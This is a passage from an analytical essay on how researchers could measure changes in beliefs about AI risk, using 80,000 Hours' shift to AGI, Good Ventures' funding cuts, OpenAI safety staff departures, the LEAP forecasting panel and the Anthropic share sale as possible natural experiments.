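On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the staff explained that they thought AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were in place. Existing articles on other causes would stay online, but the organisation would do little or no new research into careers outside AI.

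The same announcement contains good evidence of reverse causation. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and many of its staff already considered it the organisation's top priority. Its career advisers already favoured people interested in AI, although its podcast still covered various topics. A survey of staff after March 2025 would therefore find much concern about AI that the new strategy did not cause.

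The staff has grown since then. 80,000 Hours (2025) counted the equivalent of 24.1 full-time staff in 2022 and 36.8 in 2024, and 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports 50 staff in early 2026. The counts are not quite comparable, because the older ones include contractors and a share of the operations team at Effective Ventures, the charity that used to house 80,000 Hours. The organisation became independent of Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025, twelve days after announcing its new strategy, and had to take over its own finance and personnel work. Fifteen of the 50 staff work in operations, so some of the growth is probably unrelated to AI.

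Nobody appears to have published a count of staff who left because of the change, so the net gain of 13 may hide some departures. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours reported that the new focus had brought more energy and excitement among staff. It also warned that keeping the review short had made it more positive than it would otherwise have been. The reported excitement also leaves out anyone who had already resigned over the strategy.

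New staff at 80,000 Hours are likely to raise the average level of concern about AI, because the organisation selects for it. In a call for applicants to eight positions, Koehler (2026) wrote that 80,000 Hours wanted more people who care about making advanced AI go well. Suppose 25 of the 37 people there in 2024 (68%) considered AI the most important cause. If nobody left or changed their mind and all 13 additional staff agreed, the share would rise to 38 of 50 (76%).

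The figures for the audience are more detailed, but they point in different directions.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 4.6 million | 6.0 million | 6.6 million | Fell late in the year |
| Newsletter subscribers at year's end | 279,000 | 429,000 | 563,000 | Slower growth |
| Hours spent on its content | 446,000 | 531,000 | 579,000 | Over twice the 2024 total by September |

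80,000 Hours attributes the fall in visits and the slower growth of its newsletter mainly to a cut in its marketing budget, from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. It made the cut after an analysis found that its advertisements were not attracting promising users cheaply enough. The explanation is plausible, because both figures had risen quickly while the organisation was spending heavily on advertising. The fall in visits may therefore not mean that readers left because they disagreed about AI.

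Most of the extra hours came from video, including a new YouTube channel about AI whose first long video had 5.1 million views by September 2025. Many of those viewers had probably never used 80,000 Hours before, so the total could double even if every reader interested in global health had left.

One reader of the announcement feared that loss. She argued that newer projects could not soon replace an adviser that had built up trust over thirteen years, and she would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied, agreeing that the organisation might not reach its traditional audience as well and that this could even reduce its impact on AI.

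The loss could also affect the EA Survey. In the 2024 survey, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved in EA. If it now mainly attracts people worried about AI, later surveys may show rising concern about AI because of who joins. But the effect could be small, since people who come for AI may skip EA, as many Dutch students seem to have done.

### Why users are the better group to study

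Users of 80,000 Hours had much less influence on the decision than its staff did, so reverse causation is a smaller problem for them. The organisation also has a record of what many of them believed beforehand. Its application form for career advice asks which problems the applicant considers most pressing, and it received 17,393 applications in 2023 and 2024. (Some people will have applied more than once.)

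A researcher could contact these applicants now, including those who have stopped reading, and ask the question again. Those who originally named global health or animal welfare were more exposed to the change than those who named AI, because the new strategy removed the material they had come for. But a researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly attribute to 80,000 Hours a difference that rapid progress in AI could have caused. That progress could have persuaded many people to switch from global health to AI, while people who already put AI first could not make that switch.

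A better comparison would be between people who started with the same priorities but used different advisers. Probably Good, which 80,000 Hours recommends to people interested in other causes, kept a broad approach. If its users who cared most about global health moved towards AI as often as similar users of 80,000 Hours did, the new strategy probably persuaded few people. But the two advisers may attract different kinds of people, so the researcher would need to check whether the two groups' priorities were changing at the same rate before 2025.

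The study should include only people who applied before the announcement. Afterwards, 80,000 Hours set a higher bar for applicants who were not mainly interested in AI. It also became more selective overall, which reduced the number of advice calls by about 20%. In later data, the advisers' choices would look like a loss of interest among users.

### Open Philanthropy

The second change began with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) directed. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several smaller areas of work. These areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. The foundation stressed that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and that the decision did not reflect the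 value of the grantees' work.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas. Grantees and other observers worked out that the areas included the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and research on "digital minds", meaning AI systems that could have experiences that matter morally. Rethink Priorities lost support for its research on wild animals and invertebrates, though another funder agreed to fund its insect work through 2026. The head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, believed his organisation had become ineligible too.

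The official explanation was that the foundation had expanded into too many areas for its leaders to follow properly. Money was also becoming scarcer. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was now working more with other donors and that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders had planned.

Moskovitz gave a more personal account in public replies to critics. He thought some of the work burdened the wider EA movement as well as himself. He objected when readers summarised this as a fear of bad publicity, because he was also short of time, energy and political influence. He also felt responsible for whatever he funded, and did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

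The foundation's decision to drop digital minds is more like an outside shock than the one at 80,000 Hours, because a donor's embarrassment or exhaustion gives grantees no reason to change their minds about the subject. If new research had convinced the donors that AI systems could not be conscious, the grantees would have read it too, and some might have left the subject even with their funding intact. Given the donors' actual motives, the loss of support is a more likely cause of any later change in the grantees' beliefs or careers. The decision also surprised the grantees, and Open Philanthropy's chief executive apologised for it.

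The choice of which grantees to drop was much less random. Moskovitz said the cuts fell on areas where he had little conviction and expected a lot of trouble. People who work on unpopular subjects may differ from other grantees in how much they trust institutions or how seriously they take speculative risks. Lightcone's head thought the policy excluded people for their methods, associations and conclusions. If he was right, comparing dropped grantees with those who kept their funding would partly mean comparing unconventional thinkers with conventional ones.

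One way around this is to compare people within the areas that lost support. A researcher whose grant ended a month after the decision had to find money almost at once, but a colleague with two years left on her grant could wait. Open Philanthropy had set those dates before the decision, so they should have little to do with how people's views would have changed anyway. The comparison assumes that Good Ventures honoured its existing grants.

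Another reason grantees outside the affected areas are a poor comparison group is that the cuts may have affected them too. Several people said the cuts had made others who relied on the same donor more cautious, and Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect. A grantee who kept her funding might therefore have avoided unusual topics or given more conventional survey answers.

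Good Ventures partly reversed its position in October 2025, which allows a further test. It became willing to support work on digital minds again, along with more projects in a few other areas, including right-of-centre AI policy. The announcement did not mention wild animals or invertebrates. If researchers returned to digital minds but not to the animal work, renewed funding would be one likely reason, though growing public interest in AI could be another.

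The main limitation is that the cut was small. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. A 10% cut would equal the pay of 46 people at $100,000 each, and the actual cut was smaller. Much of the known loss fell on animal welfare, so it is weak evidence about beliefs in AI safety. Nobody appears to have published a count of people who changed jobs as a result, and Moskovitz said that, as far as he knew, Open Philanthropy had not dismissed any staff over it.

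The changes at the two organisations are not entirely separate cases. According to the Wikipedia article *80,000 Hours*, Coefficient Giving has been 80,000 Hours' largest funder, donating more than $20 million up to 2025. There is no evidence that the funder caused the new focus on AGI, but a rise in concern about AI among both organisations' beneficiaries would not count as two independent results.

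### OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees called for his reinstatement. He returned within days, and three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Over the following year, many of OpenAI's safety researchers left.

The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained, which means about 14, or 47%, had left. Some later accounts say more than half had left, perhaps because "16 left" can mean that 16 remained or that 16 departed. The figure is one former employee's estimate, but it is credible because news reports from the time name 13 departing people.

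It is less clear how many of the 14 would have left anyway. Turnover at OpenAI seems to have been high in general, since Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on AGI readiness, described his six years there as long by the company's standards. If 20% of safety researchers normally left in a year, about four of the 30 would have gone in the first eight months of 2024 without any crisis. The natural comparison is the departure rate among OpenAI's other researchers, which the company has not published. At least one departure was involuntary, as OpenAI reportedly fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune, 2024).

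Hiring reduced safety researchers' share of OpenAI's workforce more than departures did. At the time of the crisis, 30 of the company's 770 employees were safety researchers, or 3.9%. A year later it had about 1,700 employees, so their share would have fallen to 1.8% even if all 30 had stayed. Only 16 remained, which made their share 0.9%, assuming OpenAI had hired no replacements.

### Three reasons for leaving

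People may leave an AI company because they now think AI is more dangerous, because they no longer trust the company to handle the danger, or because they want different work. Only the first reason necessarily involves a change of belief about AI. Five former OpenAI employees gave public explanations that help distinguish these reasons.

| Leaver | Departure | Stated reasons | Closest route |
|---|---|---|---|
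| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | AGI was fairly close and OpenAI was not ready; its leaders were consolidating power | Less trust |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Safety had become secondary to products | Less trust |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | More independence and freedom to publish | Different work |
| Rosie Campbell | After Brundage | Could do more outside; unsettled by changes at the company | Different work and less trust |
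| Steven Adler | Reported in January 2025 | The race to AGI was a very risky gamble | AI riskier |

Leike had led the team responsible for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point. He was objecting to the company's response to a danger he had already been working on.

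Brundage, by contrast, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him and that he could study AI policy more impartially from outside. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, but he still recommended working at OpenAI to most people who had the chance. He had also been among the first employees to call for Altman's return, so signing that letter was a poor predictor of who would stay.

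Futurism reports that Campbell decided to leave OpenAI after Brundage resigned and the company dissolved the team he had led. Their departures are therefore not independent, and a statistical test that treated them as independent would overstate the evidence. Campbell also had several reasons for leaving, as did probably many people who gave only one.

Adler comes closest to the first route. The headline of *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) attributes to him the view that AI laboratories were gambling with humanity, but he may have believed this for years. Showing that he changed his mind would require an earlier estimate of the risk, and none of the five appears to have published estimates both before and after the board crisis.

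These explanations point more to distrust and working conditions than to new beliefs about AI, but they cover few of the people who left. Brundage, Campbell and Adler resigned after Kokotajlo made his count, so the table includes only two of the roughly 14 people he counted. Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his concerns but said he could not speak for them all. Some of those who left had reportedly signed agreements restricting what they could say, and people who leave for undramatic reasons, such as a better salary, have less cause to explain themselves in public.

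The board crisis also came too late to be the original cause of some exits. Kokotajlo had considered leaving before November 2023, and said that the crisis had "sealed the deal". If others felt the same way, the crisis brought forward departures that disagreements over safety had already made likely. By October 2024, Fortune (2024) had also reported that OpenAI gave staff only nine days to test its GPT-4o model before release. The short testing period, which came after Altman's return, was a separate reason for safety researchers to lose trust.

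These exits probably lowered the company's average estimate of catastrophic risk, the opposite of the effect of evaporative cooling. Suppose the 30 safety researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other 740 employees put it at 5%. The average would be 6.0%. If 14 of the safety researchers left and nobody else did, the average would fall to 5.5%. The effect could grow over time because, as Kokotajlo told Goldman, majority opinion and incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company.

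The average in the AI safety field may not have changed at all. Brundage planned to work on AI policy at a non-profit, and Campbell intended to pursue safe AGI from outside OpenAI. Counting them as leaving the field would confuse a change of employer with a loss of interest. Kokotajlo also knew people who had stayed at OpenAI and moved to teams where they could do similar work.

### Which change comes closest to a natural experiment?

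Good Ventures' withdrawal meets the conditions best. The affected grantees did not expect it, and its causes had little to do with changing beliefs about AI risk. But Good Ventures did not choose the areas it left at random, and the withdrawal also affected grantees who kept their funding. The staggered end dates of existing grants could address the first problem, but only for a small number of people.

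The new strategy at 80,000 Hours ranks second if the study follows users rather than staff. Users did not make the decision, but the AI progress that prompted it could have changed their beliefs directly. The marketing cut also makes the audience figures almost useless for measuring who left. In practice, this is the most promising of the three to study, because thousands of people had recorded their priorities before the change. Good Ventures' decision is a cleaner shock, but it probably affected too few people in AI safety for even a careful study to detect a moderate effect.

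OpenAI ranks last of the three, although it has the only published count of departures. Altman's dismissal was sudden, but the disagreements that drove researchers out had started earlier. After the dismissal, the company changed its board, dissolved safety teams and more than doubled its staff. The leavers' explanations are useful evidence about why particular people resigned, but we can't tell from them how many would have stayed if the board had never acted.

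## A fixed panel of experts through the AI advances of 2025 and 2026

The surveys of AI researchers around ChatGPT's release drew a fresh sample each time, so they could only suggest that individuals had changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people five or six questions about once a month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for at least three years. A year before AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, LEAP recorded what several hundred experts expected from AI in the subject.

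### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it listed highly cited AI scientists, authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Invitees could also recommend others, and the institute asked them for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, to avoid recruiting only like-minded friends.

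| Field | People on the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The panel had 339 experts in its first three surveys, so the other 59 presumably joined through recommendations and other routes. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accurate forecasts.

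The experts who joined the panel differed from the group invited. About 28% of the experts in the first survey had ties to EA, compared with 14% of the people invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18%. When the institute gave the overrepresented groups less weight, its average results hardly changed.

Keeping people on the panel has been easier than recruiting them. Expert responses fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, then by only 4% between the second and third. (The first figure may be slightly too high. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts in the second survey, and if no more than 339 answered the first, the fall was at most 18%.)

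A panel can have a high completion rate among current members but a low overall response rate. NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in Panels* gives the example of a survey company that recruits 10% of the people it approaches. Of those recruits, 60% fill in a profile, 30% of those with profiles remain active, and 60% of active members complete a given survey. The company could advertise a response rate of 60%, but multiplying the four figures gives an overall rate of about 1%.

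### What a matched comparison leaves out

Comparing only people who answered both surveys leaves just the stayers' term of the identity, S1 − S0, so newcomers can't affect the result.

People who stopped answering also drop out of the comparison. The institute has their first answers, so it can check whether they began with different views from those who stayed, but it can't tell how their views changed afterwards. If an expert decided that AI was overhyped and quit the panel because monthly forecasting seemed a waste of time, the second average would not include her new view.

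### The same question nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute has published one such comparison so far, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It covers the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will have been by 2040.

The question uses a scale by the writer Nate Silver, who modelled it on the Richter scale for earthquakes.

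| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel |
| 10 | An event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

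Each person divides 100% among the six levels. Someone who gives 20% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 30% to level 9 has an expected level of 0.2 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.1. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so the step from 8 to 9 is a much larger difference in impact than the step from 5 to 6.

| Group, people who answered both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
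| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice also moved up, from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

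About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. If those percentages describe the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. A split that uneven would occur by chance almost one time in five.

The average rise is more convincing because it also includes the many small moves. If individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, which roughly fits the share of large moves, both rises would exceed their margins of error, which would be about 0.12 levels for experts and at least 0.23 for superforecasters.

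Dropout is a bigger worry than chance. The panel had only 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 were experts. At least 60% of the experts in the first survey were therefore still answering nine months later, compared with the 14% whom Zhang and colleagues could match after three years. The average change among all the original experts would be zero if the other 40% had lowered their forecasts by an average of 0.3 levels, but there is no particular reason to think they did.

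Being on the panel may also have changed people's answers. The institute publishes each round of results, and members can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Some superforecasters may have raised their forecasts because they saw that the experts expected more, rather than because of any new AI system. The question also has no correct answer that the institute could reward, so members had less reason to think hard about it than about a question such as electricity use.

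The scale measures how much AI will matter, whether for good or ill, so a higher level does not mean more concern. Superforecasters raised their forecast of AI's importance the most, and in the same survey 69.8% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

### Timelines without an earlier answer

Despite its title, the institute's article reports a change for only the importance question. The questions about when AI would reach particular abilities had no earlier answers to compare with.

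The experts' median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence is conditional on its arrival before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, or half of 80%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The question is also about when most panel members will *agree* that such a system exists, so a member could change her answer because she had revised her opinion of her colleagues rather than of AI. Such questions are easy to misreport. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers discussed a similar error in the institute's description of another question, and the institute corrected it.

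Members also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. For the end of 2026, the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that experts expected by December had already happened.

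### Mathematics as a dated shock

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked its experts to estimate the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help solve one.

| Chance by the end of | Lower quartile of experts | Median expert | Upper quartile |
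|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

A year later, OpenAI's AI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under extreme conditions. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the problem on 28 August 2026 and that they finished within 88 hours. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September. In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

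September is a better date than November for studying LEAP's question. The question was about any one Millennium problem, so the Navier–Stokes proof had already effectively settled it. A member who had raised her estimate to nearly 100% in September had no room to raise it again in November, however much the second proof surprised her. Measuring that surprise would require a separate forecast for the Riemann hypothesis, made between the two events.

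Quanta Magazine reports that results on a related set of equations, from 2013 onwards, led mathematicians to suspect that Navier–Stokes might break down too. That made the answer less surprising, so the news for AI forecasters was who had found the proof and how quickly.

### How surprised were the experts?

A forecaster who put the chance at 60% should be less surprised than one who put it at 10%. But 60% was the median forecast for 2040, and the proof came within a year. LEAP did not ask for the chance of a proof by September 2026, so we have to infer it from the other answers.

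The simplest way is to assume that the chance was the same every month. The end of 2027 was about 28 months away when the experts answered, and the proof came after about 12. If *p* is an expert's probability for 2027, then:

**Chance within a year = 1 − (1 − p)^(12/28)**

For the median answer of 10%, this gives about 4%.

LEAP will count a problem as solved only if the Clay Mathematics Institute reports a solution, and the prize rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

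Someone who reads the question as Mayland does and answers it for 2030 is estimating the chance that a proof will be published by the end of 2028, 40 months after the survey. Replacing 28 with 40 in the formula and using the 2030 probability gives a second estimate.

| Forecaster | Chance of a proof within a year, from the 2027 answer | From the 2030 answer, allowing for the two-year wait |
|---|---|---|
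| Lower quartile of experts | 1% | 3% |
| Median expert | 4% | 6% |
| Upper quartile of experts | 9% | 19% |
| Mayland | 1% | 14% |

Either way, the median answers imply a chance of around one in twenty, so the proof should have surprised most of the panel. The choice matters a great deal for Mayland, because his answer for 2027 makes him look like one of the sceptics, although he expected more from AI than most of the experts did. The estimates are rough, since AI was improving and the monthly chance was probably rising.

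### What a surprise should change

The earlier probability also limits how far the proof should change a forecaster's *other* beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any hypothesis after an event is its earlier probability multiplied by

**chance of the event if the hypothesis is true ÷ overall chance of the event**

The numerator can't exceed 1, so a forecaster who had given the proof a 19% chance can multiply her probability of rapid AI progress by at most about five, while one who had given it 6% could multiply his by more than 15.

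That is only an upper limit, because forecasters who were equally surprised by the proof could learn different amounts about AI from it. Suppose two forecasters both gave rapid progress a 10% chance and the proof a 6% chance. The first thought the proof had a 42% chance if progress was rapid and a 2% chance otherwise, so the proof should raise her belief in rapid progress from 10% to 70%. The second thought mathematics had little to do with progress in general and put those chances at 7.8% and 5.8%, so the proof should raise his belief only to 13%.

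The second position is plausible. Several panel members pointed out that proofs are unusually easy to check, which makes mathematics a favourable subject for AI. Mayland mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse. Someone who accepts it could be impressed by the proof and still doubt that AI will soon run a warehouse.

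LEAP can partly distinguish these cases because members explain their forecasts in writing. Some experts gave low probabilities because they thought today's language models could not produce the new concepts such a proof would need. The proof contradicts their reasoning, so they should now expect more from AI in other fields. Others gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule, and they have much less to reconsider. Sorting members by the reasons they gave in 2025 would measure exposure better than sorting them by the probabilities they gave.

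### Surveys on either side of the proof

The institute planned from the start to repeat the Millennium question after a year, but it does not appear to have published the new answers. The latest published results seem to be from the tenth survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. That survey closed on 7 July 2026, two months before OpenAI's announcement.

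If the repeat ran on the same dates as in 2025, it would have been open for 21 days before the announcement and eight days after it. That would resemble the accidental timing of the 2022 EA Survey, but the institute would also have everyone's answer from a year earlier, so it could check whether early and late respondents had differed before the news.

Asking the same question again would be of limited use, though. A member who fully accepts the proof could still answer 2% for 2027, because the two years won't have passed. She might even be unsure about 2030, since the Clay Mathematics Institute took more than seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Her answers would depend more on how she expects the prize committee to act than on what she thinks of AI.

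A question about the dangers of AI would be more informative, and LEAP already has a baseline for one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey, which ran in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and the chance of one on that scale directly caused by AI. Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate for all other causes, which allows the same within-person comparison that the 2022 tournament could have supplied for ChatGPT.

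Suppose a member's estimate for AI rises from 3% to 5% by early 2027 while her estimate for all other causes rises from 4% to 4.5%. The extra change for AI is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 percentage points.

The institute could then compare members whom the proof surprised more with those it surprised less. If the extra change averaged 1.5 points in the first group and 0.5 in the second, greater surprise would account for the one-point difference. Members answered the importance question twice before September 2026, so the institute can use those answers to check whether the two groups were already moving apart.

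### A run of advances

The proof was also one of several surprises. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%. In mid-May 2026, days after the eighth survey ended, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart (The Washington Post, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026).

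One survey before these events and one after can't separate their effects, as was also true of ChatGPT and the systems that followed it. Someone who answered in September 2025 and again in December 2026 would have lived through the programming result, the Erdős result, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, along with every new model released in between.

Each advance also makes the next less surprising. An expert who in 2025 expected nothing from AI in mathematics may have started to reconsider after the Erdős result. If so, he was less sceptical by September than his recorded forecast suggests, and less still by November. An analyst who uses his 2025 answer to measure his surprise at the Riemann proof would then greatly overstate that surprise.

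Monthly surveys could narrow the window to a few weeks, but only if they repeated the same question, and each has room for only five or six questions. The ninth survey is useful because it began after OpenAI announced the Erdős result and ended before the Navier–Stokes proof, so its baseline already includes at least the earlier advances.

Public forecasting sites update continuously, but their membership isn't fixed. In June 2026, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. The question had stricter terms than LEAP's, since the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the result. Only 17 people had made a forecast, so if the date moved sharply after September, a few new forecasters could have caused the change.

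### Changes of mind, but not of membership

LEAP provides the best evidence among these cases that individuals changed their minds, but its panel is not the AI safety field. The institute chose members for their citations, employers or expertise. Joining the panel doesn't mean joining the field, and someone who stops answering may have tired of the surveys rather than left the field. Even a perfect record of the panel's beliefs would not show whether the mathematics results brought people into AI safety or drove them out.

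Some members work in AI safety. The institute's broad definition of EA ties includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, and 28% of the experts in the first survey, possibly as many as 95 people, met it. If 60 of them had answered the importance question both times, their average change would have a margin of error of about 0.23 levels, small enough to detect a shift as large as the superforecasters'. The institute has not published separate matched results for this group.

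The panel could also record people's beliefs after they leave AI safety (L1 in the first section), which surveys of members miss. Someone who leaves a safety organisation for a bank can stay on LEAP and keep answering. The institute asked for people's affiliations when they enrolled. If it asked again each year, it could compare the beliefs of those who had left AI safety with those of people who had stayed. There would probably be very few leavers, and the panel would still exclude people who entered the field after recruitment ended.

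## A study design for the next shock, applied to the Anthropic share sale

FTX failed within ten days, too fast for anyone to survey AI safety researchers first. The next large change in the field's funding is slower, and its main dates are already public.

Shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Anthropic had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. Many of its staff and early backers support AI safety work, and many have promised to give away part of their wealth. Unlike the FTX collapse, which took money away from the field, this sale could bring in far more than FTX ever gave.

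### What shareholders have promised

*Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) values the promises at several share prices, partly from estimates by the news site TechCrunch. The table converts all the values to the sale price of $83.

| Source of money | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares but announced no timetable for giving |
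| Stock pledged by staff | $20 billion | Mostly locked up until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for staff gifts | $46 billion | Depends on the staff gifts |
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding, and locked up for as long as a year |

About half of the staff take part in the donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for every share that newer staff pledge. The estimates imply an average match of 2.3 to one, so about two thirds of the pledged stock must come from longer-serving staff.

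The donors don't appear to have announced how much will go to AI safety. If 1% of the first three amounts went to the field over ten years, that would be about $136 million a year, roughly three times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

It could also receive much less. The company's filing calls the co-founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the share price moved by more than $30 in the first three days of trading. Many staff will probably give through donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity with no deadline for paying it out. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes a historian of philanthropy as saying that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". Global health and animal charities are also hoping for some of the money.

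Lock-up agreements, which stop insiders from selling straight after an offering, will spread the money out over time. Most holders have to wait up to 180 days from 18 November, until 17 May 2027, though the company's first-quarter results could release them sooner. The co-founders have to wait up to a year for most of their shares. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the filing of 10 November let current and former staff sell up to 10% of their group's locked shares from the first day of trading, and set four dates between mid-December and early February when other holders might sell some of theirs. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, an EA Forum post, predicts that money will reach donor-advised funds no earlier than the second quarter of 2027.

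### A sale that people saw coming

EAs had been discussing this money for almost a year before the public sale. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* dates the conversation to early December 2025, when Jeff Kaufman, the director of SecureBio Detection, speculated about a share sale. He reasoned that a donation would do more good before the new money arrived than after, so he planned to give before then. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares privately. In June, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a public sale. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October.

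Some people acted on these signs. In July, Coefficient Giving increased its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. An EA Forum thread, *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, asked how the community could prepare better than it had for FTX's money in 2022. Someone might have left another job in 2026 to start an AI safety organisation because they expected such organisations to have more money in 2027.

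A comparison of beliefs just before and just after 19 November would therefore miss much of the effect. Sant'Anna and Xu state the condition that it would violate, which they call *no anticipation*. In the notation used earlier for parallel trends, with Y₀(1) for the belief a person holds before the event when it is going to happen, the condition is

**E[Y₀(1) | exposed] = E[Y₀(0) | exposed]**

Before the event, the people it will affect must hold the same beliefs on average as they would if it were never going to happen. Sant'Anna and Xu require this among people with the same measured traits. Suppose the prospect of wealth lowers shareholders' average estimate of AI risk by 3 points during 2026, and the money itself lowers it by another point in 2027. A study that starts in November 2026 will report an effect of 1 point instead of 4.

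The best remedy is to use two baselines. A baseline from before December 2025 would capture the whole effect, but it exists for only some people, mainly respondents to the 2024 EA Survey and the first rounds of LEAP. A new survey in early 2027 could include everyone and would still come before most staff can sell most of their shares, but it would measure only what happens when the money arrives. A researcher should report the two results separately, because their average would estimate neither effect.

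### A membership list with a past date

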